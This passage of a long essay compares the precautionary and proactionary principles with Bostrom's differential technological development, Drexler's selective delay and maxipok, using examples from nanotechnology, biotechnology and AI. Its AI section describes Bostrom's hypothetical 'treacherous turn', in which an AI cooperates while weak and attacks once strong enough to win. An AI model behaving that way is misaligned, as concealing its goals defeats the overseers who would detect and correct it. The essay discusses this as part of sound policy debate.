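Other parts of the principle favour restriction. The harm would be extremely severe if the same change made smallpox deadlier. Regulators could not assume that adaptation would reduce the harm much, because vaccination had failed to save half of the mice. Publication is also irreversible. The decision then depends on whether the probability of harm was "significant", and on this Bostrom could report only a suspicion. Nobody could responsibly collect the evidence needed to meet the regulator's burden of proof,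 because that would require making the altered smallpox virus and testing it on people.

A careful regulator could still have used More's rules to defend a narrow restriction, such as withholding the details of the method for two years while laboratories worked on a vaccine. A general ban on altering viruses would fail the test of proportion. But the researchers published quickly, and a presumption of freedom allows them to do so while the regulator is still investigating. Liability would not help much either, since a court would struggle to hold the researchers responsible for an attack by a stranger who had read their article.

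More has a good reply. Through "learning by acting", scientists discovered the danger in laboratory mice rather than in an epidemic, and a ban on the research would have left them unaware of it. Bostrom worried that everyone else could learn from the same article. He expected genetic medicine to produce better vaccines and cures, but he saw no guarantee that defence would always keep pace with attack, and he could not see how open research programmes would contain dangerous results, however grave.

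### Dangers without a precedent

More's preference for addressing proven, immediate and more certain threats is sensible for a health ministry with a fixed budget, but someone worried about existential risk cannot accept it. A threat of extinction stays hypothetical until it happens, is usually distant when prevention is easiest, and is always less certain than malaria. It therefore ranks last on all three criteria until it is too late to prevent it.

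More's triage would reverse much of Bostrom's rough ranking of the causes of sudden extinction. Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth and engineered disease fifth, above natural disease and asteroids, which have killed on a large scale but are ninth and tenth. Nuclear war, ranked second, is an exception because the weapons already exist.

More's way of combining certainty with expected value is also mistaken. He tells decision makers to choose the measure with the best expected result "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats". But an expected value already accounts for uncertainty, because it multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, so also giving priority to the more certain threat counts the uncertainty twice. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing six billion people is an expected loss of six million lives, which is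 worse than the certain loss of one million.

The rules on proportionality and irreversible harm, however, support restriction, since extinction is as severe and irreversible as a harm can be. A regulator who accepted Bostrom's figure of 25 percent or more would surely call that probability significant. More's principle could then justify very strong restrictions, but only if the regulator could defend such a subjective estimate as "available science".

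More had two general answers to fears of this sort. The first was that people keep getting better at adapting to and repairing the side effects of technology. This answer fails for extinction on his own terms, because the discount for adaptation is zero when nobody is left to adapt. The second was that the risks of stagnation are "at least as real as those of technological advancement". Billions more people would need food, new diseases would appear, and people would keep dying of existing diseases and old age.

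The argument from stagnation is the stronger of the two, and Bostrom partly agreed with it, since he counted permanent stagnation as an existential disaster. But delaying one dangerous technology for twenty years is not stagnation, so to object to the delay, More has to show either that it would spread to other technologies or that the deaths in the meantime outweigh the reduction in risk.

### The same argument about AI

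In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that people should delay human-level AI until they had solved the *control problem* of how to control what a superintelligence would do. Ben Goertzel, who was developing the open-source AI system OpenCog, answered with More's principle. In a review article also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) accused Bostrom of showing that a disaster was possible and then writing as if it were likely. People would build and teach an AI rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, so they can't infer how likely it is to be indifferent to humans from the fact that most possible minds would be.

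Goertzel imagined "Joe Caveman" warning his colleagues that farming could kill everybody. Goertzel wrote that the caveman might have been right about the possibility, but that humanity did not get beyond apehood by being precautionary. A weakness of this argument is that farming spread from place to place, and a group that failed at it did not destroy the others. We also can't learn much about fatal gambles from human history, because humanity has survived all of its gambles so far.

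Goertzel conceded that More's principle does not settle particular cases, and that Bostrom could reply that the stakes justify extreme measures even if catastrophe is unlikely. But he estimated the odds differently, thinking advanced AI fairly unlikely to kill everyone and quite likely to protect people from terrorists with other new weapons. He argued that stopping all such technologies would require a global police state, while stopping only AI would give up its protection. He admitted that these were intuitions, and recommended going ahead in a "thoughtful but proactionary way".

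In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) made a more careful argument for the same conclusion. He accepted that nobody had solved the control problem, but distinguished unsolved problems that existing trends could be expected to solve from those they could not. In early 2016 nobody could build an electric car that ran 600 kilometres on one charge, yet engineers could reasonably plan for one because batteries kept improving. Nobody should build cages for a live *Tyrannosaurus*, however, because no existing trend leads to the time machine needed to fetch one. Agar thought the control problem was like the battery problem in that continued progress in AI would solve it, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

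His reason was that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a New Zealand city but could not plan a trip there. Agar called such systems clumsy agents. He argued that if machines become capable gradually, their early attempts at harm will be obvious and ineffective, and programmers can correct them. He also expected many AI systems to develop side by side and restrain any that turned hostile.

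This prediction that people will get many trials directly answers the complaint that trial and error cannot work for existential risks. It depends on people being able to detect bad goals early. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. A programmer would see nothing to correct in such a machine until it was too late. Goertzel suggested looking for this behaviour in experiments on weaker systems, which is better than assuming it won't happen. The comparison with batteries is also generous, because battery makers could point to years of measured improvement and Agar offered no such record for control.

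Agar admitted that some risk would remain and compared accepting it to going for a morning jog, which briefly raises the chance of a heart attack but is worth it for most healthy people. Better cancer treatment, for example, might justify a small risk from AI. But joggers risk only their own lives, and doctors have seen enough of them to know roughly how big the risk is.

More has continued to defend his principle for AI. In a 2023 essay he borrowed a list of eight conditions that would all have to hold for a catastrophe, such as the AI being uncontrollable and deceptive. Multiplying so many probabilities gives a small number; eight independent conditions at even odds, for instance, come to less than half a percent. The futurist David Wood objected that there are many routes to catastrophe, so one should add their probabilities. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, also proposed letting people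 learn from errors that cause local "harm" while treating the risk of global "ruin" differently.

More replied in a comment below the article. He agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks, but still preferred to think in terms of obstacles for the specific scenario of AI doom. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible without safeguards. He wanted to hold its makers and users accountable through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance, and he opposed a central AI agency because industries tend to capture their regulators. These measures suit Wood's "harm" well, but they work poorly for "ruin" because nobody could collect compensation afterwards.

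In January 2026 More debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the transhumanists, More stressed the danger of *not* using advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of aging and AI could help. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards over his demand for perfect safety. A decade earlier, Goertzel had noted the difficulty with More's argument, which is that whether a benevolent superintelligence arrives in 2030 or 2300 matters enormously to someone alive today but perhaps very little to humanity over its whole history.

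More's forecasts also weaken the argument from ageing. In Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More doubts that current language models will lead to superintelligence or solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, a short delay would cause fewer deaths than his argument suggests.

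## Bostrom's proposal to change the order of arrival

Joy and More disagreed about whether people should develop certain technologies at all. Bostrom doubted that anyone really had that choice where there was a lot of money to be made, and thought governments could achieve more by influencing which technologies came first. He made the case in five paragraphs of his 2002 paper, which are easier to examine as a list of steps:

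1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development.
2. Nobody can make a ban completely watertight, at least for technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories.
3. For some technologies, a single breach of a ban could be fatal to everyone.
4. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and potentially the sequence in which they arrive.
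5. Policy should therefore aim at the sequence, by delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the others.

The claims about profit and influence are general statements of fact, but Bostrom hedged both and gave no historical evidence for either. He also tied his doubts about bans to "today's world", with its many independent powers and fairly limited surveillance, so they might not apply under different conditions.

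How easily people can evade a ban, and how much harm evasion does, depends on the technology. Bostrom contrasted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with robots that copy themselves in the wild. A ban on the chemicals does most of its good even if a few factories cheat, but a single laboratory that released the robots could destroy everything. Nuclear weapons are also dangerous, but they are much harder to make in secret. So the case against relying on a ban applies in full only to technologies that people can develop in secret and that could do irreparable damage in a single release. An ordinary ban remains an option for most technologies, because they don't meet both conditions.

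The argument about profit also depends on the assembler being a short step from a robot that could eat the biosphere, because only the assembler would make money. Bostrom thought the step might be very short. In one of his scenarios, plans for the destructive robot are already on the internet when a laboratory finishes the first assembler.

Bostrom also assumed, without saying so, that some orders of arrival are safer than others and that people can recognize the safer ones in advance.

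A delay is a ban with an end date, so we should expect people to break it too. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody breaks the ban with fatal results. A twenty-year delay then has an 18 percent chance of failing, while a permanent ban has a 63 percent chance of failing within a century and a 95 percent chance within three. But the delay is safer only if people do something useful with the twenty years, such as building a defence. Otherwise they face the same danger when it ends. The two halves of the proposal therefore belong together, because delay gives people time to build the defence, and building it faster shortens the delay needed.

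Holding back a technology is harder than speeding one up, because it takes the cooperation of nearly everyone who could develop it. Bostrom remarked that the extent of people's power over timing "depends on how we define 'we'". A single foundation can pay for work on a vaccine without asking anyone's permission, but it can't stop a foreign army from working on a weapon.

### Nanotechnology and biotechnology

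For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defence systems in place "before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". This is a more modest aim than developing the defence before the means of attack, which was probably impossible. A worldwide immune system against tiny self-copying machines would consist of tiny machines too, and only someone who already had assemblers could build it. Policy could still influence how far the means of attack spread before the defence was ready. In the meantime, a few organizations would hold an extremely dangerous technology, and somebody would have to keep it from everyone else.

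Biotechnology is easier in this respect. Bostrom's list of things to speed up includes vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. A better mask can be made without creating a new virus, so some of these could be ready years before an attack. They would also help against ordinary epidemics. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom also recommended better monitoring of disease, stockpiles of antidotes and rehearsals of emergency quarantine. He thought such programmes probably deserved a larger share of defence budgets even if one ignored existential risk.

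In biology, delaying harmful technologies is harder than speeding up beneficial ones. Bostrom wanted to delay "biological warfare agents and their vectors" (vectors are whatever carries the disease to its victims). But the researchers who made the deadly mousepox virus were working on pest control, so a policy of delaying weapons would not have affected them. Bostrom offered no method for delaying discoveries made by accident in useful research.

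Bostrom did consider developments that help attack and defence equally. He called them neutral for security unless the country making them is one "we identify as responsible", in which case they are an advantage because they increase its lead over potential enemies. This makes the proposal partly about which countries get a technology first. Any government could apply the same advice to itself, and rivals who all followed it would be in an arms race. Bostrom took that danger seriously elsewhere in the paper, citing an argument that nanotechnology would give rival states stronger reasons to build up their arsenals and to strike first than nuclear weapons had.

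Bostrom thought that some technologies could reduce many risks at once, including information technology, human intelligence enhancement, surveillance and even superintelligence. Surveillance is particularly important because its weakness was one reason he expected people to evade bans. Better surveillance could help governments enforce a delay, so speeding up one technology would make it easier to slow another. He admitted in a footnote that dictators could use surveillance too, and recommended the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which the public can also watch the agencies that watch it.

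### Delay enforced by force

In the less well-known and much harsher section just before the proposal, Bostrom asks readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built the first assembler. Dangerous self-copying machines will be much easier to make than a defence against them, and other laboratories will soon have their own assemblers because nearly all the research is in the open literature. He thought that someone in this situation would eventually release a destructive machine, and that the only remedy was to stop assemblers from spreading until reliable defences were in place.

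Bostrom's proposed controls could stop short of a ban, limiting the uses of assemblers "temporarily but effectively", with thorough monitoring. He hoped most countries would accept them voluntarily. Other countries would try to persuade any that refused, and would use force or the threat of it if that failed. Bostrom argued that the mere decision to develop the technology without adequate regulation would count as an act of aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought an intervention should do no more than necessary, and suggested that it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country, most of whom would have had little to do with the decision.

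Bostrom wanted the public to think about this case well ahead of time, because democracies struggle to act decisively before they have seen what is at stake, and a demonstration of an existential risk might kill everyone.

So differential technological development always included some restraint. Bostrom accepted temporary controls on a particular technology, even though they would require inspections everywhere and perhaps a war. These controls are at least as coercive as anything Joy proposed, though Joy wanted some knowledge left undiscovered, while Bostrom wanted only to limit who had a finished invention.

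Bostrom's reasons for doubting bans also apply to temporary controls, although these may be easier to maintain because they need to last only until the defence is ready and would begin when very few laboratories could build an assembler. If the work needs no large factory and most of the science is public, the coalition may not know which country to threaten unless monitoring already works almost perfectly. The plan also gives a country with nuclear weapons a reason to use them, and Bostrom didn't discuss what should happen if the country that refused was too strong to attack.

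### What he kept of precaution

In his footnote, Bostrom accepted the part of the precautionary principle that calls for acting on the best current estimate of a risk. This is close to the Rio Declaration's rule that a lack of full certainty does not excuse delay. He distrusted rules about the burden of proof, which counts against the Wingspread statement and presumably against More's later principle.

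The burden of proof matters less when deciding which technology to develop first than when deciding whether to permit one. A regulator who must approve or reject a product needs a rule for cases where the evidence is poor. A funder choosing between vaccines and a technique for altering viruses can compare the two on a best guess, without asking the scientists to prove anything. But the burden of proof matters again when the decision is to hold a technology back. In the assembler scenario, Bostrom lets other countries treat development without sufficient regulation as aggression before anything has gone wrong, which in practice places a very heavy burden on the developer.

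### Drexler's selective delay

People have long tried to keep the peace by spreading defensive technology. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, begins with the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they developed methods of defensive warfare and taught them to threatened cities, hoping to make aggression impractical.

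Bostrom's direct predecessor was the nanotechnologist Drexler, whom he cites repeatedly. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) went through the possible ways of stopping research on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence and expected none of them to work.

| Strategy | Why Drexler rejected it |
|---|---|
| Personal restraint | Other researchers carry on the work |
| National or regional bans | They work only where the public has power, so a more repressive state takes the lead |
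| A worldwide agreement | Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps with no natural stopping point, and inspectors can't find microscopic machines or software |
| Military force | One power would have to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons and then watch the whole world forever |

He was nearly as doubtful about the alternatives to stopping. A secret crash programme by the democracies might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking while it still could. A balance of power would not be stable, because a country that fell one day behind in self-copying machines or advanced AI might lose everything. He thought joint development with the Soviets was more practical than it sounded, but it could leave both sides with fearsome weapons and no protection.

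Drexler still saw a role for opponents of new technology. He thought the world would need "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to postpone threats until it was ready for them, and he wanted opponents' pressure "to help guide advance, not to halt it". Foresight International's *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, a review of the book, interprets him as arguing that people can't slow the pace of change but can gain enough foresight to steer it. That fits most of the chapter but omits selective delay, the part closest to Bostrom's proposal.

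*Engines of Creation* is also much more specific than Bostrom's paper about how to delay a technology. Drexler imagined that whoever built the first assemblers, the "leading force", would release them only in restricted forms. *Limited assemblers* would make houses, cars or toothbrushes, but could not make anything outside their programming, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Scientists would get *sealed assembler laboratories*, thumb-sized devices containing a work space no wider than a human hair. They could build whatever they liked inside and get information out, but any attempt to break in would set off a small charge that destroyed the contents. The leading force could also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers.

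These tactics would reduce both the supply of the dangerous version and the demand for it. A country that can already get cheap houses and good medicine has less reason to start its own assembler programme. Drexler still called them "delaying tactics", since some people want power and would eventually succeed. Preventing that forever would take worldwide policing on a totalitarian scale, "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

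Drexler wanted to use the time to build *active shields*, the artificial immune systems that Joy later rejected. He suggested developing them through a game in which engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit threats against shields inside sealed laboratories. The winners would move on to tests in Earthlike environments in space. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would give the defenders the equivalent of a million years of engineering.

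Drexler had two reasons for thinking that a shield could win. Living things still hold off viruses and bacteria after a billion years of competition, and an established defender has prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles, whatever the technology. He admitted that biological defences have often failed too, but this is a bigger problem than he allowed. When an immune system fails, one animal dies and the species continues, whereas a single failure of a shield around the whole biosphere might be final. The plan therefore needs a defence that practically always works, and his examples show only that defences often do.

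Drexler extended the idea to ordinary weapons. He described an automatic system in space that would shoot at missiles only when it detected a mass launch, and that could not distinguish one side's missiles from the other's. It would use weapons technology, but no general could aim it at anyone. If engineers can build such systems, whether a technology protects or threatens depends partly on its design, and people who want to change the order of arrival can work on design as well as choose between existing fields.

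Bostrom took a good deal from Drexler's book, citing it for the active shield, the period of danger before the shield is ready, and the sealed laboratory. Bostrom's willingness to use force also has a parallel in the book. Drexler rejected conquest as a way of suppressing research, but he expected the leading force to have an overwhelming military advantage for a time and thought it would probably use it to stop opponents from catching up. Drexler wrote his plan for one breakthrough and for the democracies during the Cold War, and Bostrom generalized it into a rule for comparing any two technologies.

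### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

In his reply to Joy, Kurzweil argued that the development of self-copying technologies was inevitable, a stronger claim than Bostrom's "probably". He called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight, and thought relinquishment could be part of the answer if it was "fine-grained", meaning that researchers would give up a narrow capability but continue to work in the wider field. His example came from the Foresight Institute's guidelines, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also mentioned the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine must get the codes for copying itself from a central secure server.

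This preserves most of the benefits that Joy's plan would give up. Patients would lose very little if medical robots couldn't reproduce in the wild. It also protects well against accidents, since a machine that depends on a server can't reproduce out of control when the server is off. It protects much less against malice, which worried Bostrom more, because a terrorist will not sign the guidelines or build machines that require a code.

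Kurzweil's rule is also permanent, so researchers would never build the forbidden machine. Bostrom, by contrast, expected that somebody would build it eventually and wanted a defence ready first. The two ideas are fairly easy to combine, because a narrow agreement among responsible laboratories is one way to delay the machine. The agreement would slow the people most likely to build it soon and leave them free to work on the defence.

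### What *Superintelligence* added

Bostrom returned to the subject in 2014, in a chapter of *Superintelligence* on strategy. By then he had a more general reason for thinking that dangerous technologies would arrive, which later became known as the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He had stated it in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), a paper he first circulated in 2007.

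EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic" and describes the conjecture as covering all the capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Taken literally, this version can't be right because, as Sandberg points out, the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilization has finite resources and time. There must therefore be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. He finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilization could get a significant capability if someone, perhaps an individual or a small group, wanted it.

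Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with old ideas that people eventually carried out. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with a rotating screw, and helicopters came a few centuries later. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about using genetics to improve human health, and doctors now have gene therapy. The list is suggestive, but it contains only successes. The conjecture is also almost impossible to refute, because it sets no date by which an idea must be carried out.

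The missing date in "eventually" is useful to Bostrom, though, because a technology can be feasible long before anyone builds it, which leaves plenty of room to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg adds that Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the machine's parts accurately enough, so for well over a century something other than engineering held it back. People could also have flown in hot air balloons much earlier than 1783, since paper lanterns used the same principle before the year 200.

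The conjecture replaces the 2002 claim that nobody can stop a profitable technology. It doesn't depend on profit or on how well governments currently enforce bans, and it allows for very long delays. It does not apply if technological effort effectively stops. But Bostrom's definition counts a permanent halt as an existential disaster, so anyone who accepts both the definition and the conjecture must expect to face the dangerous technologies at some point, unless disaster comes first. Sandberg, by contrast, thinks the threat of world-ending inventions is a good reason to try to make the conjecture false through coordinated action, although he is pessimistic about the chances of success.

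Bostrom also added the idea of *technology coupling*. Two technologies are coupled if developing one reliably leads to the other, either because one requires the other or because one is an obvious next step. His main example was brain emulation, or copying the workings of a human brain onto a computer. Someone might want emulations to arrive before other kinds of machine intelligence because they expect emulations to resemble people. But emulation research would also teach engineers how brains work, and they might use that partial knowledge to build a brain-like AI that didn't resemble people. Speeding up emulation research could therefore cause that AI to arrive before emulations.

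Coupling between technologies limits how much people can change the order in which they arrive. Sandberg observes that telescopes had to wait for clear glass, and that Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would need an engine with enough power for its weight. Nobody could have reversed either order. Other technologies develop fairly independently, so their order may be a matter of chance. A technology that arrives first can attract most of the investment, set the standards and shape the regulations for whatever follows, or make a rival unnecessary, as petroleum did with whale oil.

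Sandberg imagines two histories in which technologies arrive in a better order. In the first, vaccines exist before long sea voyages begin, and the peoples of the Americas escape the epidemics that Europeans brought. This could have happened with smallpox, since records of inoculation in China date from 1549 and the practice may be centuries older, although somebody would still have had to offer it to the people who needed it. In the second, space rockets come before nuclear weapons, so some people already live on other planets when the bomb appears, and humanity is more likely to survive a nuclear war. This example is less convincing, because rockets that can reach other planets can also carry bombs to other continents. Countries would have had long-range nuclear missiles almost as soon as they had nuclear weapons, without the years in which only slow bombers could deliver them.

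### Risks that grow with time

*Superintelligence* also distinguishes two ways risk can depend on time. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer people stay in it. One example is the danger from asteroids while nobody can deflect them. A *step risk* comes from making a transition and disappears once the transition is over. It depends much more on how well people prepare than on how quickly they move. Bostrom compared it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

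For a state risk with a constant yearly probability *h*, the chance of disaster within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. The period of vulnerability, when people can build a dangerous technology but have no adequate defence, is roughly a state risk of this kind. Suppose the means of attack will arrive in 2040 and the defence in 2060, and each year between them carries a 2 percent chance that someone causes a fatal disaster. The chance of disaster over the twenty years is then 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent.

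| Policy | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2040 | 2060 | 33% |
| Delay the attack ten years | 2050 | 2060 | 18% |
| Speed up the defence ten years | 2040 | 2050 | 18% |
| Delay both ten years | 2050 | 2070 | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Delaying the attack shortens the gap as much as speeding up the defence by the same amount, while postponing everything equally does not reduce this particular danger. On this view, Joy's and More's positions both look incomplete, because a general slowdown or acceleration matters only if it changes the length of the gap.

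The pattern depends on the yearly risk staying constant, but the risk would probably rise as more people learned to use the technology. The last years before the defence arrived would then be the most dangerous, so bringing the defence forward would be even more valuable. The rising risk also explains why Bostrom cared so much about keeping assemblers in few hands during the gap.

With a step risk, the danger lies in the transition itself, so postponing it can help even when no rival technology is involved, provided people use the extra time to prepare. But they remain exposed to every state risk while they wait. The added risk from waiting twenty years is tiny for asteroids but might not be for nuclear war, so the right length of delay depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

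### The two definitions compared

The 2014 wording differs slightly from the original. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book's central claims, gives it in full.

| | 2002 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | "Implementation" of dangerous technologies | "Development" of dangerous and harmful technologies |
| Delay above all | No mention | Those that raise existential risk |
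| Speed up | "Implementation" of beneficial technologies | "Development" of beneficial technologies |
| Speed up above all | Those that reduce the hazards of other technologies | Those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies |

Both versions keep the two halves. The change from "implementation" to "development" may have been only a matter of style, since Bostrom already wrote about delaying the "development" of biological weapons in the 2002 paper. The change would matter if it was intended, because a government can let scientists study something and still hold back its use.

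The mention of nature matters more. A system for deflecting asteroids counts as beneficial under the 2002 definition but gets priority only under the 2014 one. The other change is that both halves now refer to existential risk. A new drug that makes burglary easier might count as dangerous under either version, but under the later one a planner has a clear reason to ignore it and focus on slowing the development of engineered viruses.

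The definition is still not simple to apply. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to speed up superintelligence, whereas the argument map lists the principle among the reasons for slowing it. The principle also appears on both sides of the map's question about cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other methods to make people smarter. Enhancement is one path to superintelligence, which is a reason to delay enhancement, but smarter people might also be better at solving the control problem, which is a reason to speed it up.

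## Maxipok and what it implies about speed

Anyone who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive needs a way to tell which order is better. At the end of his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule called *maxipok*, which says to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning "any outcome that avoids existential disaster". To apply it, a planner estimates how likely each policy is to leave humanity alive with its potential intact, and picks the one with the best chance.

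Bostrom presented maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities, because people have other moral aims besides preventing disaster. He thought that people who want to do good often drift towards projects that make them feel good, and that existential risk is badly neglected as a result because it isn't hurting anyone yet. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the priority to methods that ordinary moral prohibitions allow. The 2002 paper was less strict, since Bostrom thought the danger from assemblers could override the prohibition on attacking another country.

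Maxipok is also a shortcut for maximizing expected value, which requires estimating the value of every possible outcome as well as its probability. If all okay outcomes are about equally good, and all disasters about equally bad, the policy with the best chance of an okay outcome also has the highest expected value, so nobody has to work out how good the future would be. If okay outcomes differ a lot in value, that policy may not have the highest expected value.

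### How it differs from the other rules

Maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, has very different implications. Bostrom pointed out that nobody can reduce existential risk to zero. For example, a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago could reach Earth at any moment, whatever anyone does. Extinction is therefore the worst outcome of every option. Bostrom concluded that under maximin "we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow", because the rule favors whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near.

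Gardiner's restricted maximin avoids this example because it excludes fanciful threats, but realistic threats raise the same problem. Nuclear war might kill everyone whether or not governments delay nanotechnology, so looking only at the worst case doesn't help them decide. With maxipok, they can still prefer a 5 percent chance of extinction to a 10 percent chance.

| Rule | What decides between two policies | What people need to know |
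|---|---|---|
| Maxipok | The chance of avoiding existential disaster | Rough probabilities of disaster |
| Expected value | The average value of all outcomes | Probabilities and values of all outcomes |
| Maximin | The worst outcome of each policy | The possible outcomes |
| Precautionary principle | Whether a threat is serious and plausible enough | Some evidence of possible harm |
| Proactionary principle | Whether a regulator has justified a restriction | Evidence that harm is probable and severe |

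Precaution and proaction both provide a default choice when the evidence is poor, but maxipok doesn't. It favors whichever of delay or haste has the better chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, even if the difference is small. This makes the rule harder to use, because someone has to roughly estimate the probability of catastrophe under each policy, and defenders of precaution often doubt that anyone can. Maxipok is also much narrower. It gives a health ministry almost no guidance about asbestos, which harms many people but doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

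### Why ten million years can be a short delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each, the region could hold 10^23 people at once. If each person lived about a century, every century of delay in settling the region would mean the loss of 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second. Bringing settlement forward by one second would therefore seem to do more good than almost any charity.

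Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed, because even a long delay is short compared with the time available. If the settled region could support life at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, about as much as we would gain by raising the chance of ever settling the region by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, which is why Bostrom wrote that a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years".

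More exactly, let *p* be the chance of success without the delay, *D* the length of the delay, and *T* the time available. A delay that adds one percentage point is worthwhile if

(*p* + 0.01) × (1 − *D*/*T*) > *p*.

If *p* is 70 percent and *T* is a billion years, the longest worthwhile delay is about 14 million years. A twenty-year delay loses only one fifty-millionth of the billion years, so raising the chance of success by that much is enough to justify it. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

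This conclusion was so influential that the meaning of Bostrom's title has shifted. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from never settling space, or settling it badly, whereas Bostrom used it for the loss from settling late.

The argument depends heavily on counting a good life as equally valuable whenever someone lives it. Utilitarians commonly accept this, but many economists value future benefits less. With a discount of just 1 percent a year and a starting chance of success of 70 percent, raising that chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of less than a year and a half.

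In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restated maxipok as a rule for "impersonal" moral action, which gives weight to people who may never exist as well as those alive now. He also showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 more lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

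In the same paper, Bostrom gave a reason for patience that depends less on huge numbers. People may not yet know what the best future would look like, so it makes sense to keep options open while they become wiser. He suggested that a civilization might be doomed if it gained certain powers before it had enough insight and cooperation to handle them. In that case, the fastest route to advanced technology would not be the best.

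The huge numbers make even a tiny change in the risk matter enormously, but they don't determine which policies reduce it. Someone who thinks a delay would *raise* the risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an equally strong argument for haste.

### A halt that never ends

A follower of maxipok can accept a very long delay but not a permanent halt, which counts as an existential disaster. A world that gave up advanced technology for good would have no chance of an okay outcome, however long and happily its people lived. Bostrom first used the term "technological arrest" for a halt caused by technical difficulty alone. He also imagined a religious or ecological movement taking over the world and using advanced surveillance to stop progress permanently.

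This is partly a matter of definition, and someone who would be content with a stable, modest civilization can reject it. But such a civilization would still end when the sun made Earth too hot, in perhaps a billion years, if nothing else destroyed it first.

The Future of Humanity Institute adds that trying to stop technological progress could raise existential risk by causing conflict or by leading some countries to give up technology while others carried on, and that there are cheaper ways to reduce the risk. But it thinks trying to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons, makes sense. Maxipok permits even a permanent ban on these, because humanity can reach its potential without them.

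In 2002 Bostrom thought permanent stagnation was much less likely than sudden extinction and shouldn't dominate people's thinking. But a temporary pause can become permanent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares officials who keep postponing the launch of an AI to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but won't get into the cold water. A pause could also become permanent if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with each generation finding its own reasons for delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single country or an international body controlled the decision.

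### When a delay is worth attempting

Suppose, with invented figures, that going ahead with a dangerous technology gives a 70 percent chance of an okay outcome. If all developers delay, the chance rises to 75 percent because researchers use the time to build defences. If careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, it falls to 60 percent. Bostrom described this danger in 2002, doubting that laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology would make anyone safer if a few less scrupulous countries ignored them.

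If *q* is the chance that the delay fails, attempting it gives a 75 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q* percent chance of an okay outcome. This is more than 70 percent when *q* is below one third.

| Chance that the delay fails | Chance of an okay outcome if people attempt it | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | Delay |
| 20% | 72% | Delay |
| 33⅓% | 70% | Equal |
| 50% | 67.5% | Go ahead |

The threshold is the gain from success divided by the sum of the gain and the loss from failure, here 5/(5 + 10). If a failed delay lost only two points, people should attempt the delay if its chance of failing was below 71 percent. If a successful delay gained only one point and a failed one still lost ten, the chance of failing would have to be below about 9 percent.

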